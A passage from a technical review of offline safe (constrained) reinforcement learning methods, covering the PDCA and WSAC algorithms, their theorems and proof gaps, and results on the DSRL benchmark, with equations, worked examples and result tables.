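A(f) measures the value of π's actions relative to the logged actions in the logged states. If f is the true Q function of π and the log consists of the logging policy's own visits, A(f) equals the difference between the two policies' returns, J_r(π) − J_r(π_β).

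The reward critic minimizes 2E(f) + A(f). The cost critic g minimizes 2E(g) − A(g), with c in place of r inside E. The true Q function has no Bellman error, so if F contains it, the minimum of the reward critic's objective cannot exceed A(Q_r). Since E is never negative, A(f) ≤ A(Q_r) apart from sampling error. The reward critic therefore underestimates π's gain over the logging policy, and by the same argument the cost critic overestimates π's extra cost. The paper's main algorithm box has a plus sign for both critics, which would bias the cost estimate downward, but the equations in the text, the practical version and the proof all have a minus sign for the cost critic.

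The reward critic comes from A-Crab, which Zhu and colleagues designed for problems without a cost limit. It uses an average Bellman error instead of a squared one because each logged row shows only one of the possible next states, and squaring would count this randomness as error. The randomness cancels out in a plain average. A-Crab's reward shortfall shrinks as 1/√n with the number of rows n. Zhu and colleagues prove that the shortfall of its predecessor, which used a squared error with a correction for the noise, in some cases shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3).

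In the one-state example, suppose F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, and W every function with values between 0 and 2. Action C has no rows in the data, so its value does not affect E. If the policy gives C any probability, the critics set its reward to 0 and its cost to 1. For actions A and B they return the true values, because any departure would add more to 2E than it could gain through A(f) or A(g). C then scores −λ and A scores 0.3, so choosing C no longer benefits the policy player.

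### The policy moves first

In the 2019 method, the multiplier player moves first and the policy player answers with the best policy for that price. PDCA reverses the order. Each round has four steps:

1. PDCA fits the critics f and g to the current policy π_k.
2. A separate evaluation routine estimates the policy's cost, J_c(π_k).
3. The multiplier responds greedily. It goes to zero if the estimate is within the limit and to its maximum, λ_max, if not. With several constraints, the whole of λ_max goes to the one with the largest violation.
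4. The policy shifts toward actions with high scores, for example by natural policy gradient, which sets π_{k+1}(a | s) proportional to π_k(a | s) · exp( η · (f(s, a) − λ g(s, a)) ), where η is a step size.

The output is again a uniform mixture of all the policies.

The player that moves first needs a no-regret rule because it must choose before the other player's reply is known. The multiplier player moved first in the 2019 method, but in PDCA the policy player does, and the multiplier player can take the best reply to the chosen policy. This change also removes fitted Q iteration's maximum over actions, since the policy now changes gradually.

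With only A and B available, the always-A policy has a margin of φ = 0.2, so PDCA's rule λ_max = 1 + 1/φ gives 6. While the policy plays B less than 20% of the time, λ is 0 and B scores 0.6 more than A, so B's share grows. Above 20%, λ is 6 and B scores 5.4 less than A, so its share falls nine times as fast as it grew, on a logarithmic scale. The share settles near 20%, with λ at 6 in about one round out of ten, so the multiplier averages 0.6, as in the fitted-Q game. That game alternates between always A and always B, but with a small η, each of PDCA's later policies is close to the optimal 80–20 split.

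### The theorem

Hong and colleagues' main theorem has four central assumptions:

- F contains the true reward and cost Q functions of every candidate policy.
- W contains the density ratio of an optimal policy, and its members are bounded.
- Every candidate policy has an ℓ2 coverage coefficient, √E_{μ_D}[(w^π)²], of at most C₂.
- Slater's condition holds with a margin φ that the user knows.

The setting also requires that the learner know the reward and cost functions, that the rows be independent draws from the logging policy's occupancy measure, and that the evaluation routine's error shrink as C₂/√n. The proof needs W to contain the constant function 1, a condition that Zhu and colleagues assume in a footnote and Hong and colleagues omit from their list.

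With one constraint and enough rounds, the returned mixture then has a reward within order ε of the optimum and a cost of at most τ plus order ε, with probability 1 − δ, if n is at least of order

C₂² · log( |F| · |Π| · |W| / δ ) / ( (1 − γ)² φ² ε² ).

Here |F|, |Π| and |W| are the numbers of functions, candidate policies and weights. Hong and colleagues report that the 2019 method's requirement is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, or 10¹² at γ = 0.99. That method also made a stricter coverage assumption.

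The proof treats the two players separately. For the policy player, the key inequality is

J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k) ≤ E_{d^{π*}}[ f(s, π*) − f(s, π_k) ] + sampling error.

An exact identity for the left-hand side contains the critic's average Bellman error twice, once over the data and once over the state-action pairs that the optimal policy π* visits. Neither average can exceed E(f), which is why the critic's objective has a factor of 2. The remaining term on the right compares actions in states that π* visits, and the policy update keeps this term's average over rounds small. Reversing the signs in the same steps gives a bound on J_c(π_k) − J_c(π*). The argument does not require the data to cover π_k.

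If W lacks the ratio of π*, PDCA can still compete with any policy that meets the cost limit and whose ratio is in W. The bound on the cost violation can then no longer use the optimal multiplier, so λ_max must rise to 1/ε to keep the violation of order ε. Because λ_max multiplies the sampling error, that error must shrink to order ε², which raises the data requirement to 1/ε⁴. This version needs coverage of every candidate policy, but not Slater's condition. The formal statement in the appendix still includes the optimal policy's ratio in its assumptions, although the proof only uses the ratio of the policy being compared.

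Like DPDL, PDCA achieves exact feasibility at the original 1/ε² rate by using a stricter target, τ − φε up to a constant. In the one-state example with ε = 0.05, this lowers the target from 0.2 to 0.19 and the best achievable reward from 0.42 to 0.414. The proof also requires W to contain the density ratio of an optimal policy for a limit tightened by a fixed fraction of φ. If that limit were 0.1, the policy would play B 10% of the time, with ratios of 1.8 on A and 0.2 on B.

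### What takes the place of Bellman completeness

The theorem might seem to contradict the lower bound mentioned earlier from Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*), which shows that full coverage and realizable Q functions are not enough.

In their construction, only the choice between two actions in the starting state matters. Action 1 leads to a known, permanent reward. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states. From a state in the subset, the process moves with probability α to a state X, which gives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise to a zero-reward state. From an intermediate state outside the subset, it moves with probability β to a state Z, and otherwise to the same zero-reward state. The log contains all intermediate states equally often, but no row starts in Z, so the learner never sees Z's reward.

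| | Intermediate states in the hidden subset | α | β | Value of action 1 | Value of action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Version 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

The values leave out a common discount factor. Action 1 is better in version 1 and action 2 in version 2, yet the overall frequencies in the log are identical, with one eighth of the rows from intermediate states leading to X and three eighths to Z. Only repeated visits to the same state distinguish the versions, because a state that has led to X once does so again with probability 1/4 in version 1 and 1/2 in version 2. Repeats are rare when there are far more states than rows. Foster and colleagues show that every algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) rows, where S is the number of states.

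The problem arises even though no density ratio exceeds 16, so coverage holds, and realizability holds too. The reward at Z is α/β, so every intermediate state has the same value whether or not it is in the subset, and F needs only two functions, one for each version.

PDCA also assumes that the class W contains the density ratio of an optimal policy. In version 2, that policy takes action 2 and visits exactly the hidden subset, so its ratio is positive there and zero on the other intermediate states. To be sure of containing this ratio, W must include one function for every possible subset. With a million intermediate states, log |W| is about 562,000, and the theorem's data requirement grows in proportion to log |W|, so the two results are consistent.

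In this example, Bellman completeness also requires F to contain one function per subset, because applying version 2's update to version 1's Q function gives values three times as high inside the subset as outside it. PDCA's assumption is easier to work with, because it concerns a single policy and adding functions to W can never break it. But choosing W still requires prior knowledge. Foster and colleagues warn that without it, such a class may be prohibitively large.

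Their log includes intermediate states that no policy can reach, whereas PDCA assumes that a policy collected the data. A second theorem covers logs that policies could have produced. The required number of rows then grows as the smallest of three terms: one that grows almost as fast as S^(1/3), one exponential in the coverage coefficient, and one exponential in 1/(1 − γ). Both theorems concern logs of separate rows. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that whole trajectories remove the barrier if the Q function of every policy is linear in known features.

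### Why the multiplier needs full coverage

The multiplier player's half of the proof has to bound its regret against any fixed λ between 0 and λ_max, which is the average over rounds of

(λ_k − λ) · (τ − J_c(π_k)).

This expression contains the cost of π_k itself, and a comparison with π* cannot replace it. The greedy rule works when the estimated cost is close to the true cost, because λ_k is then the best reply and the product is at most about zero. But π_k is an intermediate policy, and the logged data may not contain the actions it takes.

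Suppose that, in some round, the policy plays A and C half the time each. A has no cost, but the log contains no data on C, whose cost could be anything from 0 to 1. The policy's cost could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5, and the data are not enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit of 0.2.

Using the cautious end of this range does not solve the problem for this proof. If C's true cost is 0 but the estimate is 0.5, the multiplier goes to 6 when it should be 0, and the regret in that round is 6 · 0.2 = 1.2. The Lagrangian then includes a bonus of 1.2 for staying under the limit, which is more than any policy can earn in reward, so a high Lagrangian value no longer implies a high reward. If C's true cost is 1 but the estimate is 0, the multiplier stays at 0 when it should be 6, and the regret is 6 · 0.3 = 1.8. If an error in either direction persists over many rounds, the theorem gives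 no useful guarantee.

Hong and colleagues therefore use a separate evaluation routine, rather than the cost critic, to update the multiplier. The critic is deliberately biased, and its objective permits extra Bellman error whenever the relative cost rises by at least twice that amount. The separate routine is meant to give an accurate estimate, which is the only reason the theorem requires coverage of every candidate policy.

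This obstructs the proof but does not show that the problem is impossible. In the one-state example, the critics score C below A in every round, so C's share would shrink and the error would average out. PEDI also avoids the difficulty in linear problems, because both of its players use the same penalized costs. Hong and colleagues suggest that relaxing full coverage would probably require pessimistic costs and a different rule for the multiplier. Wei and colleagues' 2024 method drops the adjustable multiplier and uses a fixed penalty weight.

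Full coverage also does not guarantee that a suitable evaluation routine exists. The paper's definition requires the routine to estimate the return of π accurately whenever the data cover π and F contains its Q function. Foster and colleagues extend their lower bound to this task of estimating the return of one given policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a different paper with the same main title as theirs, reaches a similar conclusion even when the data consist of whole trajectories.

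The example routine that Hong and colleagues take from *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* has an error proportional to a factor that measures how far F is from Bellman complete. Their claim to need only coverage and realizability therefore holds for the critics, but the multiplier may still require a form of completeness. One could instead evaluate π by minimizing E alone, which works if W contains π's density ratio. PDCA would then need W to contain the ratios of all candidate policies, and Ko and colleagues list this as its assumption.

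### The experiments

For a general W, fitting each critic means solving a min-max problem, with the minimum over F and the maximum over W. Zhu and colleagues call such a critic computationally efficient. Ko and colleagues disagree and say that PDCA is not oracle-efficient (it needs more than a polynomial number of calls to standard optimization routines).

In their experiments, Hong and colleagues avoid the search by letting W contain every function with values between 0 and a constant C_∞. The maximum is then C_∞ times the average positive error or the average negative error, whichever is larger. This W contains the optimal ratio if C_∞ is large enough, but the class is so large that the theorem's bound becomes useless. Noise in the next state also no longer averages out in a continuous problem, because nearly every row has its own state-action pair and thus its own weight. As a result,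 even the true Q function gets a positive E. This does no harm when transitions are deterministic.

The practical version trains another neural network to minimize E alone and uses it to estimate the cost for the multiplier. As in fitted Q evaluation, nothing makes this estimate more pessimistic for actions missing from the log.

The first test used random CMDPs with 10 states and five actions. The data came from a mixture of the uniform and the optimal policy, so they covered every action, as the theorem requires. Over 10 repetitions at each dataset size, PDCA did better than the fitted-Q game and about as well as COptiDICE. Another test used newly generated data on the four Real-World RL tasks that Lee and colleagues had used. PDCA beat COptiDICE on the cart, and the two were comparable on the walker and the humanoid. On the four-legged robot they earned similar rewards, but COptiDICE tended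 to exceed the limit.

The comparison with CPQ used five tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, in which a simulated ball, car or four-legged "ant" must circle within a boundary or run within a speed limit. Hong and colleagues trained each method on the same logs with cost limits of 10, 20 and 40, using three random seeds per limit. The table gives averages over the nine runs, with costs divided by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation.

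| Task | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | COptiDICE reward | COptiDICE cost | PDCA reward | PDCA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 5.04 | 0.22 | 3.53 |
| AntRun | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| BallCircle | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 2.61 | 0.63 | 2.29 |
| BallRun | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.59 | 3.52 | 0.55 | 3.38 |
| CarCircle | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 3.14 | 0.22 | 2.42 |

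PDCA's average cost was more than twice the limit in four of the five tasks. It was lower than COptiDICE's in all five, though only by 0.01 in AntRun, and PDCA earned less reward than COptiDICE in every task except AntCircle. CPQ exceeded the limit only in BallRun, but it earned almost no reward in the two ant tasks.

Hong and colleagues conclude that neither CPQ nor COptiDICE generally beats PDCA on both reward and cost, although in their results CPQ did so in two tasks, BallCircle and CarCircle. The difference in reward was negligible in BallCircle, but in CarCircle CPQ earned more than three times PDCA's reward at about a seventh of its cost. The constrained decision transformer, a sequence model they also tested, generally did best.

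Two features of the evaluation make PDCA's costs harder to interpret. Averaging over the three limits gives the strictest one the most influence. A policy that always had a cost of 40 would score 4, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.33, even though it meets the loosest limit. PDCA's result is also an average over policies saved every 2,500 training steps, to approximate the mixture in the theorem, so early, poorly trained policies count as much as late ones. The gap to CPQ in CarCircle is too large for either feature to explain. Unreliable cost estimates for intermediate policies could produce violations like these, but the experiments do not test that explanation separately.

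## 2024: a penalty in place of the multiplier

PDCA needs full coverage because its multiplier depends on the estimated cost of every intermediate policy. Weighted Safe Actor-Critic (WSAC) replaces this multiplier with a penalty weight λ that the user fixes in advance, and it penalizes only cost above that of a reference policy. Wei, Peng and colleagues published an early version of WSAC in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for offline CMDPs* (2024), and a revision changed both the critics and the penalty.

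The revised theorems use normalized returns, while the critics estimate ordinary discounted sums, which can reach V_max = 1/(1 − γ). The paper writes the constraint as J_c ≤ 0 with costs between −1 and 1, which is the same as subtracting τ from each cost.

### When a fixed weight is enough

Suppose that the true returns were known. One could then maximize

J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − τ)₊,

where (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Unlike the Lagrangian, this objective gives no bonus for staying below the limit.

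In the one-state example, C has the same true cost as B, which is 1, and a lower true reward, so only A and B matter. If the policy plays B with probability p, the objective is

0.3 + 0.6p − λ · (p − 0.2)₊.

Up to p = 0.2, more of B adds reward without any penalty. Beyond that point the slope is 0.6 − λ, so the best policy for any λ above 0.6, whether 0.7 or 1,000, is the 80/20 mixture, with a reward of 0.42. The plain Lagrangian with λ fixed at 0.7 would choose A every time, because it adds 0.7 to the objective for each unit of cost below the limit. The fitted-Q game therefore has to converge to λ = 0.6.

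This is known as an exact penalty in optimization theory. In general, the weight has to exceed the optimal multiplier λ*. Breaking the limit by x can raise the reward by at most λ*x, so a penalty with a larger weight subtracts more than the violation adds. Slater's condition bounds λ* by 1/φ, so any weight above 5 is large enough in the example, where φ = 0.2.

### One actor and two critics

WSAC has to work with estimates, and it organizes them as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and followers then respond. The leader is the policy, or actor, and the followers are a reward critic f and a cost critic g. With PDCA's A for the relative value of the policy's actions and E for the worst weighted Bellman error, the game is

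actor: maximize over π: A(f) − λ · (A(g))₊

reward critic: minimize over f in F: A(f) + β · E(f)

cost critic: minimize over g in G: −λ · A(g) + β · E(g)

The cost critic's E has c in place of r, and G is the function class for costs.

A(f) is the estimated gain in reward over the logged actions, which the reward critic minimizes. A(g) is the estimated extra cost, which the cost critic maximizes. The term with β limits both distortions by penalizing disagreement with the logged transitions. As in PDCA, the critics never overestimate the gain or underestimate the extra cost, apart from sampling error, and this holds for any β ≥ 0.

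The penalty compares the policy with the log rather than with the cost limit τ. Subtracting τ from every cost shifts g by a constant, which cancels in A(g), so the limit doesn't appear in the game. In the one-state example, half the logged actions are B. With accurate critics and λ above 0.6, the actor's objective peaks at p = 0.5, where the cost is 2.5 times the limit.

The algorithm in the theorem lets the user replace the log with another reference policy, π_ref. In each round k, it fits the critics f_k and g_k to the current policy π_k. The actor then shifts probability toward actions with high scores

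f_k(s, a) − λ · ( g_k(s, a) − g_k(s, π_ref) )₊,

using a no-regret rule such as natural policy gradient. Wei and colleagues call this an aggression-limited objective. The output is the uniform mixture of all the policies.

### Why intermediate costs may be wrong

The reference policy has no excess cost over itself, whatever the cost critic looks like. Comparing the actor with π_ref should therefore give, on average over rounds and over the states that π_ref visits,

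E[ f_k(s, π_ref) − f_k(s, π_k) + λ · ( g_k(s, π_k) − g_k(s, π_ref) )₊ ] ≤ ε_opt,

where ε_opt is the error of the no-regret rule and shrinks with the number of rounds. The penalty is never negative, so dropping it leaves a bound on the estimated reward shortfall. The reward difference is at least −V_max, so the average excess cost is at most (V_max + ε_opt)/λ. The same identity that PDCA uses for its policy player turns these into bounds on the true returns, and it needs data only where π_ref goes.

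Suppose instead that C's true cost is 0 rather than 1, but the critic still estimates its cost as 1, and some π_k plays C half the time. In PDCA, this kind of error in the separate cost estimate could produce the wrong multiplier and invalidate that half of the proof. In WSAC, it only steers the actor away from C, and the comparison still holds because the reference policy never plays C.

The early version lacked this protection. It penalized (g)₊, the estimated cost above the limit, so with a pessimistic critic, it could penalize the comparison policy too. Its reward bound contains λ/(1 − γ) times that policy's average penalty, which the theorem assumes is small.

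Wei and colleagues conjecture that no primal-dual method can work without full coverage, citing Cui and Du's result that single-policy coverage is not enough for offline two-player games. The analogy is weak because an opponent's actions change the next state and so require data, whereas a multiplier changes only the weight on the constraint, which has a known effect on the Lagrangian. Hong and Tewari had already proved a guarantee under partial coverage for a primal-dual method, though only for linear problems.

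### The theorem and two repairs

The main theorem assumes that F and G contain the true Q functions of every candidate policy, and that W contains the density ratio of π_ref. The weights in W are bounded, and C₂ bounds the ℓ2 coverage coefficient of π_ref. With β = 2, the returned mixture π̄ then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_r(π_ref) − J_r(π̄) ≤ O(ε_stat) + ε_opt

J_c(π̄) − J_c(π_ref) ≤ O(ε_stat) + ε_opt + V_max/λ

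where, up to a term that shrinks as 1/N,

ε_stat = V_max · C₂ · √( log( |F| |G| |Π| |W| / δ ) / N ).

The analysis assumes neither Slater's condition nor Bellman completeness. The early version used a squared Bellman error, needed approximate completeness and had an error of order N^(−1/3). For a million rows, ignoring constants, that error is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the later version.

The proof has a gap when π_ref is stochastic. The printed score penalizes each action separately, so it penalizes the reference policy's higher-cost actions even though the policy's average excess is zero. With the 80/20 mixture as the reference and λ = 1, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.9 − (1 − 0.2) = 0.1, so the actor ends up always playing A. Its reward is 0.3, against 0.42 for the reference, and more data would not close the difference. This matters because optimal policies in a CMDP are often stochastic.

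A small change fixes this by subtracting λg_k(s, a) from each action's score only in states where g_k(s, π_k) exceeds g_k(s, π_ref). The comparison above then holds for any reference policy, because the penalized objective is concave in the policy's action probabilities. The rule resembles PDCA's greedy multiplier, but it uses the critic's own values, and the proof doesn't require those values to be accurate.

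The cost critic also needs a larger β. Dividing its objective by λ leaves a weight of only β/λ on the Bellman error, while the proof requires at least 2. With β = 2, λ can be at most 1, but it must be large to make V_max/λ small. In the one-state example, let λ = 10, keep the 80/20 reference, and use the same critic and weight classes as in the PDCA example. Once the policy plays A more than 60% of the time, the critic's optimum assigns a cost of 1 to A and 0 to B. The actor then shifts back toward B and settles near a cost of 0.4, above the theorem's bound of 0.3. Giving the cost critic its own weight of 2λ fixes this.

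Even with both repairs, λ may have to be very large to keep the V_max/λ term small. At γ = 0.99, keeping it below 0.01 requires a λ above 10,000. A larger λ also requires more rounds, roughly in proportion to λ², because the error of the no-regret rule grows with the range of the scores. By the exact-penalty argument, such large weights may often be unnecessary. If π_ref is the best policy at its own cost level, a weight clearly above the optimal multiplier for that level is enough to keep the excess cost on the order of the other errors.

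### No less safe than the reference

A separate theorem takes the logging policy as the reference and allows any β that grows more slowly than √N. It shows that the learned policy earns at least as much reward as the logging policy and incurs no more cost, up to errors that vanish with more data, more rounds and a larger λ. Wei and colleagues call this safe robust policy improvement. Zhu and colleagues had shown the corresponding property for reward alone. The repair to the score is still necessary when the logging policy is random, but the cost critic no longer needs the larger weight. Because A measures exactly the gain over the logging policy, the critics' pessimism is enough by itself.

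The theorem protects against harm whatever β is chosen, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. At β = 0 the critics can ignore the logged transitions and rate almost any departure from the log as bad. The actor then does best by copying the log, which satisfies the theorem but doesn't improve the policy.

A policy can also be no less safe than the reference and still exceed the limit τ. If J_c(π_ref) is below τ by more than the errors in the bound, the learned policy is safe. If J_c(π_ref) equals τ, the learned policy may exceed the limit slightly. If the reference has a cost of 0.5 and τ is 0.2, the theorem allows the learned policy a cost of 0.5, since the penalty applies only to cost above the reference's.

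A user with a partly unsafe log could choose a safer reference, such as the policy that always plays A in the one-state example. With that reference and λ above 0.6, WSAC stays at a cost of 0 and a reward of 0.3, leaving the cost allowance of 0.2 unused. It can reach a reward of 0.42 only if the reference itself has a cost of 0.2.

### The price of a reference policy

Wei and colleagues point out that if π_ref is the optimal policy, the theorem gives near-optimality at the 1/√N rate and requires the data to cover only that policy. This is of little practical use because the algorithm takes π_ref as an input, so the user would already need to have the optimal policy. In PDCA, the optimal policy appears only in the proof. Ko and colleagues accordingly list WSAC's need for a reference policy or the data distribution as a drawback.

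The logging policy is the natural choice, and if nobody recorded it, one can clone it from the data. In the tabular case, the clone chooses each action as often as it appears in the data for that state, and chooses uniformly at random in states that don't appear. The appendix bounds the gap between the clone and the true logging policy by the smaller of 1 and |S|/N, up to a constant. With 50 states and 10,000 rows, |S|/N is 0.005. The bound does not cover continuous states.

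Using the logging policy as the reference also makes the condition on W easy to meet, since its density ratio is 1 everywhere. For any other reference policy, the ratio depends on unknown transition probabilities, even when the policy itself is known, so the user has to choose a class W that is sure to contain the ratio.

Fitting the critics is hard as well. Wei and colleagues call WSAC computationally efficient because it needs no multiplier updates and no separate evaluation routine. But fitting each critic still requires minimizing over F or G while E maximizes over W. Ko and colleagues consider this min-max problem intractable for general classes and say that WSAC is not oracle-efficient. Their objection applies to the algorithm in the theorem, not to the version used in the experiments, which avoids the min-max search.

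### What the practical version changes

The practical version replaces E(f) with a constant times the mean squared Bellman error. Wei and colleagues say this follows from letting W contain only 0 and a constant C_∞, but that choice would give C_∞ times the absolute value of the average error, not a squared error. When next states are random, squaring brings back the problem that the weighted average was meant to solve. The replacement is reasonable in a deterministic simulator, because a small squared error there also keeps the weighted errors small.

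The penalty weight also changes during training, rising from 1 to at most 20, and the paper gives no rule for the increase. The critics have separate values of β, between 10 and 12 for reward and between 30 and 38 for cost. The larger value for cost partly provides the correction described above. The actor's loss uses an extra upper bound on the cost critic, between 28 and 32 depending on the task, to make the cost estimate more cautious.

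The method always uses the logged data as its reference. Each training step samples 512 rows and updates the critics with a higher learning rate than the actor. It takes the positive part of the average excess cost over those rows, rather than penalizing each action separately. Training returns the last policy instead of a mixture of policies.

### Results

The tabular test used logs from varying mixtures of the optimal policy and a random one, with a cost limit of 0.1. WSAC improved on the logging policy safely, even when the logging policy exceeded the limit. The theorem does not guarantee this, so some feature of these problems must have helped.

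In an ablation that removed one component at a time, the full method averaged a cost of 0.014 and a reward of 0.788 over 10 repetitions. Without the weighted Bellman term, the cost rose to 0.323 and the reward fell to 0.684. Removing the aggression-limited objective left both averages unchanged. Wei and colleagues write that this objective helps the method earn more reward, but the ablation shows no such effect. Possibly the low-cost actions in these problems also earned the most reward, which would leave no trade-off between the two. The results also barely changed when β varied between 0.05 and 1, or when the range of λ changed.

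For continuous control, the paper uses four simulated tasks from a public collection of logs. Two of them, BallCircle and CarCircle, were also used to test PDCA. In the other two, a small robot presses a button or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The table gives reward and then cost after 30,000 training steps, averaged over 20 episodes and three random seeds. Costs are divided by the limit of 40, so a value above 1 violates the limit.

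| Task | BC-Safe | BCQ-Lagrangian | CPQ | COptiDICE | WSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 1.13 | 0.75 / 0.27 |
| CarCircle | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.79 / 1.19 | 0.67 / 0.28 | 0.49 / 1.52 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| PointButton | 0.12 / 0.69 | 0.36 / 1.76 | 0.43 / 3.10 | 0.15 / 1.92 | 0.13 / 0.67 |
| PointPush | 0.20 / 1.35 | 0.16 / 1.01 | −0.01 / 2.39 | 0.07 / 1.18 | 0.07 / 0.52 |

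WSAC was the only method to stay within the limit in all four tasks, and its highest cost was 0.67. The evidence on reward is weaker. WSAC earned the most among safe policies in three tasks, but only by 0.01 or 0.02, a very small margin for three seeds. In the fourth, PointPush, plain imitation of the whole log was also safe and earned 0.13, nearly twice as much as WSAC.

Another test averages results over three cost limits per task. WSAC stayed safe on average in every task, with costs between 0.51 and 0.61. CPQ did better in CarCircle, with a reward of 0.71 and a cost of 0.33, against WSAC's 0.65 and 0.55. In PointPush, the constrained decision transformer had a reward of 0.21, three times WSAC's, at a cost of 0.65. On the two circle tasks, WSAC's costs were far below PDCA's under the same limits, though PDCA's evaluation included poorly trained early policies.

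It is unclear how WSAC adapted to these limits, since none of its printed training losses includes a cost limit. The CarCircle policy in the table had a cost of about 24. Dividing that cost by limits of 10, 20 and 40 gives an average of about 1.4, while the reported average is 0.55. Some setting must therefore have changed with the limit, perhaps the upper bound on the cost critic, but the paper lists its settings only for a limit of 40.

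## 2023 to 2026: tests on shared datasets

In most of the experiments described so far, each team chose its own logs and cost limits. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe DSRL, a shared collection of datasets they first released in 2023. Researchers can use it to compare CPQ, COptiDICE and the Lagrangian baselines on the same data.

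### The DSRL protocol

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators. SafetyGymnasium has 21 of them. In 16 of these, a point robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons, push boxes or drive in circles under safety constraints, and in the other five a robot runs under a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym has eight running and circling tasks, and MetaDrive has nine driving tasks.

Liu and colleagues produced the logs by training several constrained algorithms online with many different cost limits and pooling more than 75,000 trajectories. They then removed some of the trajectories that had nearly the same total reward and total cost as others. This gives a wide spread of returns but does not guarantee good coverage of state-action pairs.

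The scores use plain episode totals, without discounting or the factor (1 − γ):

normalized reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

normalized cost = C / limit

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns observed for each task. A cost above 1 is a violation. Liu and colleagues trained each method with three cost limits, from strict to loose, and three random seeds. They tested each policy for 20 episodes, so each score is an average over 180 episodes.

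### Violations and wasted reward

The two Lagrangian baselines are BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian. DSRL adjusts their multipliers with PID control, which responds to the current violation, its running total and its rate of change.

A method can fail by breaking the limit or by being so cautious that it earns little reward. The table counts both failures in the published scores, with violations first in each cell and needlessly low rewards second. A reward counts as needlessly low if the policy is safe but earns less than half of what the best safe method earned on that task. The one-half cutoff is arbitrary, but most of the cases are far below it.

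| Method | SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Neither failure (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 14 / 4 | 4 / 2 | 0 / 9 | 5 |
| COptiDICE | 15 / 2 | 6 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 6 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 15 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 8 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 17 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 8 | 4 |
| BC-Safe | 4 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 23 |

BC-Safe, which only imitates the trajectories that meet the limit, does far better than the four methods that estimate costs or density ratios. The constrained decision transformer, the sequence model that also did well in the PDCA experiments, violates the limit in 17 tasks but never has a needlessly low reward.

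CPQ is too conservative on some tasks and unsafe on others. In MetaDrive its cost is never above 0.08, but its reward is negative in all nine tasks. In the four button-pressing tasks it gets more reward than any other method, but its cost is 3.2 to 12.5 times the limit. Liu and colleagues blame inaccurate cost estimates, which make a policy unsafe when they are too low and too conservative when they are too high. CPQ's all-or-nothing filter would amplify both kinds of error. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the benchmark doesn't measure the critics' errors.

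COptiDICE rarely learns an inactive policy, as expected of a method that reweights logged actions. Its average scores are close to those from imitating the whole log. In SafetyGymnasium, for example, it has a reward of 0.37 and a cost of 2.65, against 0.46 and 3.03 for imitation. In MetaDrive, both its reward and its cost are higher than imitation's. The multiplier therefore seems to have done little to keep its policies within the cost limit.

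Task length also matters. Methods that are safe on the circling tasks in BulletSafetyGym often fail on those in SafetyGymnasium, although the tasks are defined almost identically. CPQ's car circles safely and earns a high reward in BulletSafetyGym, but in the easier SafetyGymnasium version it has a reward of 0.02 and a cost of 2.29. Liu and colleagues suggest that SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps make learning harder, which would be consistent with the theory that errors grow with the horizon.

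### What happens when the data change

Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on logs with fewer trajectories. The costs of most methods rose, and CPQ and BCQ-Lagrangian were among the most sensitive to the reduction.

Another test removed the high-reward trajectories from the lower half of the cost range. The remaining data contained safe trajectories and high-reward trajectories, but few that were both. Policies trained on it tended to have higher costs and higher rewards in BulletSafetyGym. Removing the high-reward trajectories from the upper half of the cost range instead tended to lower the cost.

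Another test relabeled 1%, 5% or 10% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. In SafetyGymnasium, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose. CPQ's autoencoder doesn't protect against this, because it makes the method pessimistic about actions missing from the log, and the relabeled actions are in the log with the wrong costs and rewards.

### Semi-gradient training

COptiDICE sets its multiplier λ from the estimated cost E_{μ_D}[w·c], which is accurate only if w is the policy's density ratio. Kim and colleagues found that a popular way of improving DICE methods violates this condition.

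After the best w has been substituted, COptiDICE's objective for the state values ν is

(1 − γ) · E_{p₀}[ν(s₀)] + α · E_{μ_D}[ h(e/α) ],

where h(y) is the maximum of w·y − f(w) over w ≥ 0. The slope of h at e/α is the weight w. The slope of the whole objective in ν(s) is the imbalance in the flow at s:

(1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · (weighted arrivals in s) − (weighted visits to s).

The arrivals come from the term γν(s′) in the advantage e, and the visits from −ν(s).

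Semi-gradient training treats ν(s′) as fixed when computing the gradient, just as fitted Q iteration treats its regression target as fixed. Several DICE methods for problems without a cost limit adopted this because it stabilized training and improved scores in large continuous tasks. But it also removes arrivals from the gradient, so training no longer makes the flow into each state balance the flow out.

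Kim and colleagues study a simple version called SemiDICE. With a cost limit, it fits Q(s, a) by regression to r − λc + γν(s′) and then minimizes over ν

E_{μ_D}[ ν(s) + α · h( (Q(s, a) − ν(s))/α ) ].

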